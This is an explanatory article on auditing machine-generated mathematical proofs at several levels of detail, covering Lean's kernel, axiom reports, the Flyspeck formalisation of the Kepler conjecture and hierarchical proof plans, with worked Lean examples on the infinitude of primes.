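# Auditing machine-generated mathematical proofs at multiple levels of detail

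## What does it mean to audit a proof at several levels of detail?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given assumptions its readers already accept. Auditing a proof means checking that the argument holds and that it proves what its author claims. An auditor can work at different levels of detail, from reading the theorem and a short outline of why it is true to following every application of a rule of logic. Mathematicians have mostly audited proofs by reading them at a level between these two.

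AI systems now write more proofs, and longer ones, than people can read. OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts on one day in October 2026, The Indian Express reported. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Only a program can check a proof that long line by line. The level of detail determines how much of an audit a person can still do and how much must be left to a program.

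### Formal and informal proofs

Most proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. Their authors write ordinary prose with formulas and rely on the reader to fill the gaps. A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, and every step applies a stated rule, so a program can check all of them. A contributor to *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018) describes a formal proof as a sequence of symbols whose correctness "can be checked by a monkey grinding an organ", and an ordinary proof as a convincing argument that one could in principle turn into such a sequence. Few authors do so. The notes to a course on formal proof, *Infinitely Many Primes*, point out that mathematicians leave out a lot of detail without realising it. These omissions keep proofs readable, but they also allow wrong proofs to be accepted.

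Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean; other proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about Lean's kernel, defines it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logical language. Lean's kernel checks a proof term, which is the fully detailed form of the proof.

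People and AI systems rarely write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify" that build pieces of the proof term automatically. Nobody needs to trust a tactic, because the kernel checks whatever it builds. According to the Lean reference manual, the worst result of a bug in a tactic is a confusing error message.

An unfinished proof has gaps. In Lean, the author marks a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which the system provisionally accepts and records. The record matters because, according to the Lean documentation, the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything. Lean can print an axiom report, which lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including any forgotten `sorry`.

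Formal proofs usually build on existing work. Most proofs in Lean, for example, use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors.

### Why reading failed for the Kepler conjecture

Journals audit a proof by sending the paper to a few expert referees, who read it and report to the editor. The best-known case in which refereeing broke down is the Kepler conjecture. Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined a long mathematical text with large computer calculations.

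The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the review lasted years, until the referees became exhausted and quit. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, they said after four years that they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. The full proof appeared only in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, and without complete certification.

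*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of the review. The referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct in every case, and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but they could not reliably check every step. They had audited the plan and sampled the lemmas, and it seems fairly clear that there were far too many smaller steps for twelve people to finish checking.

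Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof, which he announced in January 2003. An international group completed it in August 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof script. The main part of the check takes about five hours on a laptop. Checking the nearly one thousand nonlinear inequalities the argument relies on took another 5,000 processor-hours.

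The group corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the most difficult part of the text. However, it checked a version that Hales had rewritten around a different way of dividing space, not the 1998 proof itself. Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch that the original is free of errors.

Hales and colleagues write that a human auditor of the formal proof still has to run the scripts and check that they produce the theorem, read the definitions and check that the theorem means what mathematicians mean by the Kepler conjecture, look for unapproved axioms, and inspect the proof assistant itself for foul play. They add their co-author Mark Adams's rule that an auditor must assume malicious intent and may not argue that an innocent error is improbable.

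Reading the statement is a manageable job. Give every ball radius 1, and let *V* be the set of their centres, so that any two distinct points of *V* are at least 2 apart. The formal theorem asserts that for every such *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1,

$$|V \cap B(0,r)| \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2,$$

where *B*(0, *r*) is the ball of radius *r* around the origin. The left side counts the centres inside a large round container. The term *cr*² allows for what happens at the container's edge, and it becomes negligible beside *r*³ as the container grows. One can compare this with the conjecture in a few minutes, without having read any of the proof.

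The connection between the plan and its parts was more worrying. In a single session, HOL Light proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and a certain list of possible counterexamples is complete. Separate sessions of HOL Light proved the inequalities. A different proof assistant, Isabelle, proved that the list, which has 18,762 entries, is complete, and the team translated that statement into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the entire project. If it were wrong, the plan would depend on a slightly different statement from the one Isabelle proved, and neither program would detect the mismatch.

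### One theorem at four levels

The theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers is much smaller and can be shown in full. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. *Elementary Number Theory*, a textbook chapter by the Lean community, states the theorem in the form that for every natural number *n* there is a prime greater than *n*. At the coarsest level of detail, the reader sees only this statement.

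The plan uses the factorial *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It has two lemmas:

- Lemma A: *n*! + 1 has a prime factor.
- Lemma B: no prime factor of *n*! + 1 is at most *n*.

The theorem follows immediately from Lemma A, which gives a prime, and Lemma B, which shows that this prime is greater than *n*. For example, when *n* = 4, 4! + 1 is 25, whose only prime factor is 5.

In prose, the proof starts by letting *p* be any prime factor of *n*! + 1. If *p* were at most *n*, it would be one of the numbers multiplied together in *n*!, and so would divide *n*!. Since *p* also divides *n*! + 1, it would divide the difference, which is 1. But no prime divides 1, so *p* is greater than *n*.

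Nearly all of that paragraph is about Lemma B. It assumes Lemma A in the words "let *p* be any prime factor", and most readers will not notice that a proof is missing. Lean requires one, so the textbook first proves that a natural number other than 0 and 1 is at least 2, and then, by induction, that every number from 2 upwards has a prime factor. It remarks that trivial facts like the one about 0 and 1 are often among the most annoying to formalise.

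With Mathlib, which already contains Lemma A in a general form, the whole proof takes a few lines of Lean:

```lean
theorem lemma_A (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 :=
  Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd (by have := n.factorial_pos; omega)

theorem lemma_B (n p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) : n < p := by
  by_contra hle
  have h1 : p ∣ n.factorial := Nat.dvd_factorial hp.pos (not_lt.mp hle)
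  have h2 : p ∣ 1 := (Nat.dvd_add_right h1).mp h
  exact hp.not_dvd_one h2

theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, h⟩ := lemma_A n
  exact ⟨p, lemma_B n p hp h, hp⟩
```

∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ∣ means "divides". In each theorem, the statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The last two lines are the plan, and the `have h1` and `have h2` lines match two sentences of the prose. There is a finer level still, because words such as `omega` are tactics, and the proof term they build contains many more inferences than appear on the page.

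### What the auditor asks at each level

An audit checks something different at each level, and a proof can pass at one level and fail at another. For each level, the table gives an invented example of the prime-number proof failing at that level.

| Level | Question | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Is this the right claim? | The formal text reads "there is a *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* is prime". The choice *p* = 0 makes this true for every *n*, and it has nothing to do with primes. |
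| Plan | Does the claim follow from the lemmas? | Lemma B rules out only prime factors smaller than *n*. The prime could then be *n* itself. |
| Lemma | Does each lemma have a proof? | The plan uses the lemma "*n*! + 1 is prime". The theorem does follow from it, but 4! + 1 = 25 is not prime. |
| Inference | Is each inference legal? | A step goes from "*p* divides *a* + *b*" to "*p* divides *a*". But 5 divides 2 + 3 and does not divide 2. |

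A sound kernel will catch every illegal inference, but it will not catch the faulty statement in the first row, because that statement has a valid proof. The Lean manual accordingly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 that checking whether statements and definitions capture the intent of a paper "is still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

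Even a formal statement that there are infinitely many primes needs checking. Mathlib's version, displayed in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, guarantees a prime that is at least *n*, while the textbook version guarantees one greater than *n*. The difference is harmless, because one can apply Mathlib's version to *n* + 1, but somebody has to notice it and work that out. ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), an online Lean tutorial, lists five formal versions of the theorem and proves in Lean that they are all equivalent. One states that the set of primes is infinite, and another that every finite set of numbers misses some prime. Proving such equivalences is a good way to audit a statement, because if several natural readings of a claim are equivalent, it matters much less which one the author picked.

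The two middle levels seem unnecessary for a verdict of true or not proved. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof with no placeholders, every lemma has a proof and the theorem follows from them, whether or not a person has looked. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions for any proof labelled "verified in Lean", none of which is about the plan. Xataka summarises them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit some flaw in Lean?

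There are other reasons to examine the middle level of detail. When The Indian Express counted OpenAI's manuscripts, only 300 of the 719 that remained after three withdrawals had a formal proof. Without one, a kernel has nothing to check, so an auditor has to work through the plan and lemmas by hand. A kernel's verdict also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. At the Stanford symposium, Terence Tao proposed a different measure of success, "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The two lemmas about *n*! + 1 would supply most of such a talk, which nobody could give from a proof term alone.

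The idea of letting readers choose the level of detail is older than any of the AI work. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, writing proofs about computer systems in the usual mixture of prose and formulas, lost track of what he had and had not proved. In *How to Write a Proof*, he proposed arranging a proof as a hierarchy, as programmers do with large programs. Twenty years later, in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) still recommended the method because he thought it made false things harder to prove. *A Browsable Format for Proof Presentation* argues that no author can pick a level of detail that suits everybody, so a computer should let readers open up as much of a proof as they need.

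### The finished proof and the search for it

All four questions are about a finished proof. How somebody found it is a separate matter, and the check does not depend on it. Flyspeck has a good small example. Part of the work was to show that each of 43,078 systems of linear inequalities has no solution, and Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that includes

$$x - 1.42y \le 3.15, \qquad x + y \le 6, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

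Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels *y* and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 4.83, which contradicts *x* ≥ 5. A reader can check this with the multiplier and some arithmetic, whether the multiplier came from insight, trial and error, or a computer. In Flyspeck, the multipliers came from software outside the proof assistant, whose answers could be imprecise and had to be corrected first. A wrong multiplier would not have produced a contradiction.

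An AI model may try hundreds of approaches, guess, and drop most of what it tries while searching for a proof, and none of this affects whether the final text is correct. A correct final text is also poor evidence that the reasoning that led to it was good. Someone who wants to know how the model arrived at its idea, or whether to trust its reasoning on a problem where no formal check exists, has to examine the record of the search, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot check. That record is often sparse. Tao has observed that AI-assisted proofs almost entirely lack an account of how the author reached the result, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

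Readers also can't rely on the paper that accompanies a formal proof to explain the proof's argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel has checked only the argument in the code, and the paper's argument still needs its own audit.

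## What does a proof kernel check, and how small are its steps?

In Lean and Rocq, the kernel accepts or rejects a proof term by checking types, much as a compiler does for an ordinary program. If `f` turns whole numbers into text and `n` is a whole number, a compiler accepts `f(n)` as text. It rejects `f(f(n))` because `f(n)` is text and `f` takes whole numbers. The kernel performs the same operation on proofs, with a much richer collection of types.

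### Propositions as types

Lean and Rocq treat each proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so proving a theorem means writing a term that belongs to the theorem's type. A false proposition is a type with no members. A proof of "*P* and *Q*" is a pair containing a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*. A proof of "if *P*, then *Q*" is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. A proof of "for every number *n*, *P*(*n*)" is a function that turns each number *n* into a proof of *P*(*n*).

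Logicians write the claim that a term belongs to a type as a judgement:

$$\Gamma \vdash t : P$$

This reads "in the context Γ, the term *t* has type *P*". The context lists the variables and hypotheses available at that point, each with its type. Midway through the prime-number proof, the context might contain two numbers *n* and *p* and a hypothesis *h* of type "*p* divides *n*! + 1", where *h* stands for an assumed proof of that statement.

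A short list of rules determines which judgements hold. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, sets them out for Lean using only six kinds of expression: variables, references to named declarations, functions, applications of a function to an argument, "for all" types, and universes, which are the types of types. The rule to know for reading proofs is the one for application:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : P \to Q \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : P}{\Gamma \vdash f\,a : Q}$$

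In programming terms, this rule says that a function applied to the right kind of input gives the promised kind of output. Logicians know the same rule as modus ponens, which infers *Q* from "*P* implies *Q*" and *P*. A slightly more general form covers "for every" statements. If *f* proves *P*(*n*) for every *n*, then *f* applied to 4 proves *P*(4).

### One step of the prime-number proof

The proof that there is a prime above *n* contains the step "if *p* divides both *n*! and *n*! + 1, then *p* divides 1". As a theorem on its own, it looks like this:

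```lean
theorem leaf (n p : ℕ) (h1 : p ∣ n.factorial)
    (h : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) : p ∣ 1 := by
  exact (Nat.dvd_add_right h1).mp h
```

The last line is a tactic, `exact`, followed by a compact version of the term. The library theorem `Nat.dvd_add_right` turns a proof that *p* divides *n*! into a proof that *p* divides *n*! + 1 if and only if it divides 1. The suffix `.mp` picks the left-to-right direction of that equivalence. Lean fills in most of what the author left out and sends the kernel a term like this one, in which three numbers are still hidden to save space:

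```lean
fun (n p : ℕ) (h1 : p ∣ n.factorial) (h : p ∣ n.factorial + 1) =>
  @Iff.mp (p ∣ n.factorial + 1) (p ∣ 1) (Nat.dvd_add_right h1) h
```

Write *A* for "*p* divides *n*! + 1" and *B* for "*p* divides 1". The kernel then proceeds as follows.

1. It puts *n*, *p*, `h1` and `h` into the context with their stated types.
2. It looks up `Iff.mp` in the environment, its table of declarations that it has already accepted. With *A* and *B* filled in, the type of `Iff.mp` is (*A* ↔ *B*) → (*A* → *B*), so the next argument must be a proof of *A* ↔ *B*.
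3. It works out the type of `Nat.dvd_add_right h1`. The environment gives the type of the library theorem, which here expects a proof that *p* divides *n*!. The context gives exactly that type for `h1`. The result is a proof of *A* ↔ *B*, as required.
4. What remains is a function of type *A* → *B*, applied to `h`. The type of `h` is *A*, so the whole expression has type *B*.
5. It moves the four variables out of the context and into the type, which becomes "for all *n* and *p*, if *p* divides *n*! and *p* divides *n*! + 1, then *p* divides 1". It compares this with the statement of `leaf`, finds that they agree, and adds `leaf` to the environment.

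If the term had `h` in place of `h1`, the comparison in step 3 would fail because *n*! + 1 is not *n*!, and the kernel would reject the declaration.

The body of this term consists of eight applications, counting the hidden numbers but not the applications inside the propositions. The kernel can check them all without using the definition of a prime, or even of "divides". It also doesn't recheck the proof of `Nat.dvd_add_right`, because it already checked it when the theorem entered the environment.

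### Steps that are computations

The kernel compares types many times in such a check. The two types must be definitionally equal, which roughly means that they become the same expression once the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out calculations, even if they are written differently. The final line of Lemma B, `hp.not_dvd_one h2`, depends on this. It applies a proof of "*p* does not divide 1" to a proof of "*p* divides 1", as if the negation were a function. Lean defines "not *Q*" as "*Q* implies False", so the kernel unfolds the definition, finds a function type, and concludes False, which is the contradiction the proof needs.

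*Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the kinds of reduction involved. The main ones are unfolding a definition, substituting an argument into a function, and selecting the case that applies in a definition by cases. Together they can replace a long chain of inferences:

```lean
example : Nat.factorial 4 + 1 = 25 := rfl
```

Here `rfl` is the proof that a thing equals itself. To accept it, the kernel must check that both sides are the same number, so it unfolds the factorial case by case and does the multiplications. Only one step is a logical inference, and the rest are calculation. For speed, Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic on numerals. Without it, as Carneiro explains, the number 25 would be an expression that applies "the next number after" to zero 25 times.

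Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal, a rule that, according to Carneiro, Rocq's theory lacks. The length of Lemma A's proof therefore makes no difference to a theorem that cites the lemma.

Because of these computations, the amount of text in a proof is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of checkers for Lean, includes a 1.2 MB stress test that takes the official kernel 35.5 seconds to check. The same kernel checks Lean's 331.7 MB core library, `Init`, in 66.9 seconds.

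Some expressions that Lean's rules accept never finish reducing, as an example from Carneiro shows, so the kernel uses timeouts and depth limits to avoid getting stuck. There is also no program that can recognise every definitional equality in Lean's theory. A kernel can therefore fail to check a correct proof, so a timeout is not evidence that the theorem is false.

### Stored proofs and protected theorems

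Rocq's kernel also checks stored proof terms. Carneiro notes that Rocq's language has recursion built in, with a separate check on which recursions are allowed, whereas Lean generates an induction rule for every new type.

HOL Light and Isabelle, which shared the work in Flyspeck, follow another design, which goes back to Robin Milner and the LCF family of proof assistants. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that a shortage of memory prompted it. In 1972 Milner's first system ran on a computer that could address little more than 1 MB, and stored proofs quickly filled the memory. The next version, Edinburgh LCF, performed each step of a proof and kept only the resulting theorem. Paulson quotes Michael Gordon, who compared this to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

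A system that throws proofs away needs some other protection against false theorems. In the LCF design, the programming language provides it. Theorems belong to a special data type, and the only functions that can create a value of that type are the kernel's inference rules. One such rule in HOL Light, `EQ_MP`, takes the theorems "*a* = *b*" and "*a*" and returns the theorem "*b*". HOL Light treats "if and only if" as equality between truth values, so one call to `EQ_MP` does what `Iff.mp` did above. A tactic can search for a proof however its programmer likes, as *Extensibility and LCF* stresses, but it can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. The preface to the Edinburgh LCF manual, quoted in Paulson's (2012) *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, concludes: "This security releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs". Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, in *From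 LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, trace Isabelle's present kernel back to the same idea.

The disadvantage for an auditor is that by default nothing remains to inspect afterwards. Anyone who doubts the result has to run the scripts again and trust the same kernel. Supporters of stored proofs therefore appeal to the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, who led the early proof-checking project Automath. In Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's wording, which Paulson quotes, a system satisfies the criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". Sceptics can then write the checker themselves, and have to trust only their own program and the logic. Lean satisfies the criterion because it can export its proof terms to a file that outside programs can read. Writing such a program is more than an afternoon's work, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, but a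 capable amateur could do it. (How well the existing independent checkers perform is a question for a later section.)

Paulson favours a third safeguard, making the script itself readable. The other two designs ignore the author's script and will do little to reassure a mathematician who distrusts computers. If the script displays its intermediate claims, such a reader can follow the argument without trusting any software. Paulson adds that a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, because the steps will not follow the expected line of reasoning. A kernel cannot detect this kind of error. However, readability helps only if somebody reads the script, which becomes less likely as scripts get longer.

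### How much longer is a formal proof?

De Bruijn observed that translating careful ordinary mathematics into Automath made it perhaps 10 or 20 times longer, and that this "loss factor" stayed constant through a book. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk measured this ratio of formal to informal text size and renamed it the de Bruijn factor. Wiedijk also compared compressed files, so that long symbol names and indentation would not distort the ratio.

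The results were lower than de Bruijn's guess. For the Automath translation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic, the factor was 3.9, or 3.7 after compression. A computer science paper translated into Mizar, another proof assistant, had a factor of 4.6 before compression and 3.1 after, and four pages of a handbook on continuous lattices had factors of 6.7 and 4.1. More recent work in Isabelle falls in a similar range. *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) reports about four for both of its theorems, and *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) reports 5.6, after compression, for a recent theorem about diagonal Ramsey numbers.

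The exceptions show that the factor depends on how much the human author skipped, how much the library already contains and how strong the tactics are. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) estimates line-count factors of about 25, 21 and 13 for results from three papers, and attributes them to steps that the papers left out. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) has a factor below 1, although 53 of its 240 lines prove things that the paper didn't. An existing library supplied the background, and Isabelle's automatic proof search filled in many details. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls the factor "highly inexact", which seems right.

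The factor also depends on which formal text is measured. In Lean and Isabelle it is normally the script, with its tactics unexpanded. The proof assistant Metamath stores every inference, so its checker doesn't have to search for any. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016), which uses Metamath, estimates factors of 7.67 for the prime number theorem and 19.9 for Dirichlet's theorem, and warns against reading much into such comparisons. A factor of four therefore indicates how much more an auditor has to read when moving from the paper to the script, but not how many inferences the kernel checks.

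### Choosing what to check

Mathlib gives an idea of the scale at the finest level of detail. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the exported library occupies 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines. That is roughly 270 lines per theorem or definition, using Rothgang's count.

Even so, the official kernel checks all of it in only 33.7 minutes, and the fastest checker in the arena takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, at a fixed six billion per second, so that results from different computers are comparable. The tool `lean4checker` can replay a project's compiled files through the kernel, together with everything they import. According to Lean's manual, an auditor can also restrict it to chosen modules and assume that the others are correct.

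The kernel checks one declaration at a time. `Init` contains 54,475 declarations, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, so the official kernel takes a little over a millisecond on average to check each one. When it checks a declaration, it takes the types of all the others from the environment. If the kernel accepts a theorem, then the theorem follows from the statements it cites. Checking the whole library consists of many such local checks.

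An auditor can isolate a single step by stating it as a theorem with the step's premises as hypotheses, as in the theorem `leaf`. If *p* is prime, the two premises of `leaf` cannot both hold, but the step is still valid. Lemma B requires this step to reach its contradiction.

Replaying a whole library takes about half an hour, so saving computer time is rarely a good reason to check less. Better reasons are to locate an error and to reduce what a person has to read. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) shows how large that reduction can be. The project determined, for every pair of 4,694 algebraic laws such as *xy* = *yx*, whether one law implies the other, with all the proofs and refutations in Lean. Of the 8,178,279 implications that hold, only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The others follow by chaining implications or by swapping left and right in the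 laws. Somebody auditing the implications that hold could read 0.13 per cent of them and the two general arguments that generate the rest.

### Opening up a tactic

In the proof of Lemma A, `omega` invokes a procedure for linear arithmetic to show that *n*! + 1 is not 1. The reader learns only that the procedure succeeded.

Lean can show an auditor the detail behind such a line. Putting `show_term` in front of a tactic displays the term that the tactic built. Replacing the simplification tactic `simp` with `simp?` lists the library facts used, which is often a more useful level of detail than the full term. The command `#print leaf` displays the stored proof of the finished theorem `leaf`, and a display option reveals arguments that Lean normally hides.

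The expanded version can contain steps that the source doesn't show. For example, an author could have proved `leaf` with the line `rwa [Nat.dvd_add_right h1] at h`, which rewrites the hypothesis `h` into the goal. The rewriting tactic works with equalities, so it first uses an axiom to convert "*A* if and only if *B*" into "*A* = *B*". The original proof doesn't include this conversion, even though the two proofs seem to make the same argument on the page.

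### Axioms and the axiom report

An axiom is a declaration with a statement and no proof. The kernel checks that the statement is well formed and adds it to the environment, after which any proof can cite it like a theorem. An unfinished proof that uses `sorry` passes the kernel this way, because `sorry` cites an axiom named `sorryAx`.

Lean's editor marks an accepted theorem with blue double ticks. Lean's manual warns that these appear even when a lemma that the theorem cites contains a `sorry`. The axiom report, which an auditor obtains with the command `#print axioms` and the theorem's name, does reveal it. For a small example in Lean's documentation, the result is:

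```
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These three are Lean's standard axioms, and mathematicians accept what they assert:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal. The rewriting tactic used this one in the alternative proof of `leaf`.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation groups objects into classes, related objects give the same class. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, 2 and 7 become equal.
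- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type has at least one member, one may obtain a member, without any method for finding it. Lean's library derives from it the law that every proposition is either true or false.

Some proofs, such as the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 by `rfl`, depend on no axioms (Colboubrani, 2025). If any other name appears in the report, the theorem is only as reliable as that extra assumption.

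### Computation outside the kernel

The kernel is slow at large calculations because it manipulates expressions instead of running machine code. Lean therefore offers native computation, in which a tactic such as `decide +native` compiles a test, runs it, and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom asserting that answer. The kernel does not repeat the calculation.

The auditor then has to trust much more than the kernel. According to Lean's manual, this includes the compiler and every library annotation that replaces a definition with faster code. If one replacement disagrees with its definition, native computation can produce a proof of something false. Flyspeck avoided this dependence for its linear inequalities because HOL Light checked the arithmetic itself. With the Lean tactic `bv_decide`, which handles problems about strings of bits, an outside solver produces an answer and a certificate,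 and compiled Lean code verifies the certificate. The auditor therefore has to trust the compiled verifier but not the solver.

Lean used to record all such calculations under the same general axioms, including one called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change that gives each calculation its own named axiom. In Breitner's example, the report on the theorem `bv_axiomCheck` now lists `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, and clicking the name leads to the tactic responsible. Auditors can now see which results depend on the compiler and how often.

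A program generates the axiom report, and that program has had bugs. Lean's release notes record a fix for a bug that made it miss axioms cited by other axioms. Because of that bug, the report for a theorem proved by native computation could omit `Lean.trustCompiler`.

### Assumptions that the report omits

Even a correct axiom report does not cover everything a theorem assumes. Suppose an author wants to prove that for every *n* there is a larger prime, but has not proved Lemma A. The table gives three ways to write the file, with "…" standing for the lemma's statement.

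| How the author writes Lemma A | What it adds to the axiom report |
|---|---|
| `theorem lemma_A : … := by sorry` | `sorryAx` |
| `axiom lemma_A : …` | `lemma_A` |
| `(hA : …)`, as a hypothesis of the main theorem | nothing |

The last row follows from how the kernel handled `leaf`. A hypothesis is in the context during the check and then becomes part of the theorem's type. The theorem in the file is now "if Lemma A holds, then there is a prime above every *n*", and its proof is complete, so there is no gap to report.

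This is harmless when the hypothesis is obviously true. But an author could also assume that *n*! + 1 is always prime, which is false. The kernel would still accept the proof, and the axiom report would show no problem. An auditor will find the false assumption only by reading the theorem's statement.

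## How is an abstract proof plan tied to the subproofs beneath it?

Writing an unproved lemma as a hypothesis can hide a gap, but it is useful when the author does it openly, because it lets the kernel check a plan before anyone has proved the lemmas. Here is the plan of the prime-number proof on its own, with Lemma A and Lemma B as hypotheses:

```lean
theorem plan (n : ℕ)
    (hA : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1)
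    (hB : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ∣ n.factorial + 1 → n < p) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, h⟩ := hA
  exact ⟨p, hB p hp h, hp⟩
```

Lean accepts this theorem. Its proof never uses the definition of the factorial, so the same two lines would work for any other number in place of *n*! + 1, provided that both lemmas hold for that number. Once the lemmas have proofs, one more line completes the argument:

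```lean
theorem prime_above' (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  plan n (lemma_A n) (lemma_B n)
```

Here the kernel checks that `lemma_A n` proves the statement `plan` requires for `hA`, and that `lemma_B n` proves the one it requires for `hB`. If either statement did not match, the kernel would reject the line.

### Two checks that add up to a proof

*Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) defines such a plan as a finite graph in which every node carries an exact statement, including its hypotheses. An arrow from node *v* to node *w* means that the proof of *v* may use the statement at *w*. The root node carries the theorem, and the arrows may not form a cycle. The prime-number plan has three nodes, with arrows from the theorem to each of the two lemmas.

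An auditor has two things to establish. The composition check shows that the theorem *T* follows from the statements *L*₁, …, *L*ₖ at the nodes it uses:

$$L_1, \dots, L_k \vdash T$$

The subproof check shows that each *Lᵢ* has a proof. If that proof is itself a small plan that uses nodes further down, the auditor repeats both checks on it.

If both checks succeed everywhere, one can extract an ordinary proof mechanically. Because there are no cycles, one can list the nodes so that each comes after the nodes it uses. Those at the start of the list use no others, so their proofs are already complete. Further along, wherever a proof cites an earlier node, one pastes in the finished proof of that node. By the time one reaches the root, no citations remain. Sonoda and colleagues call this unfolding, and under their definition a verifier accepts a plan only if the unfolded version is a valid proof.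 In Lean, the pasting is just the application of a function to its arguments, as in the last line of `prime_above'`. Logicians know the step as the cut rule:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash L \qquad \Delta, L \vdash T}{\Gamma, \Delta \vdash T}$$

The ban on cycles is essential. If one node states that 0 = 1 and another that 1 = 0, each follows from the other, so every local step is valid but neither statement is proved. Lean rules this out because a theorem can cite only declarations that the kernel has already accepted, whereas a long prose paper has no such safeguard.

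Unfolding guarantees that a proof exists, but the unfolded proof can be too long to read. In an example from Sonoda and colleagues, a statement *B* follows from an assumption by a chain of seven implications, and the theorem is "(*B* and *B*) and (*B* and *B*)". A plan that proves *B* once needs nine inferences: seven for the chain, one to form "*B* and *B*", and one to combine that result with itself. The unfolded proof repeats the chain four times and needs 31. Each further doubling of the theorem adds one inference to the plan and roughly doubles the unfolded proof. After 20 doublings in total, the plan has 27 inferences and the unfolded proof has more than eight million. An auditor who works node by node reads each lemma once, however often the plan uses it.

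### A plan with a false lemma

Now replace Lemma B with the claim that *m*! + 1 is prime for every *m*. Lemma A becomes superfluous, because *n*! + 1 would itself be the prime that the theorem promises:

```lean
theorem bad_plan (hB : ∀ m : ℕ, (m.factorial + 1).Prime) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  ⟨n.factorial + 1, by have := n.self_le_factorial; omega, hB n⟩
```

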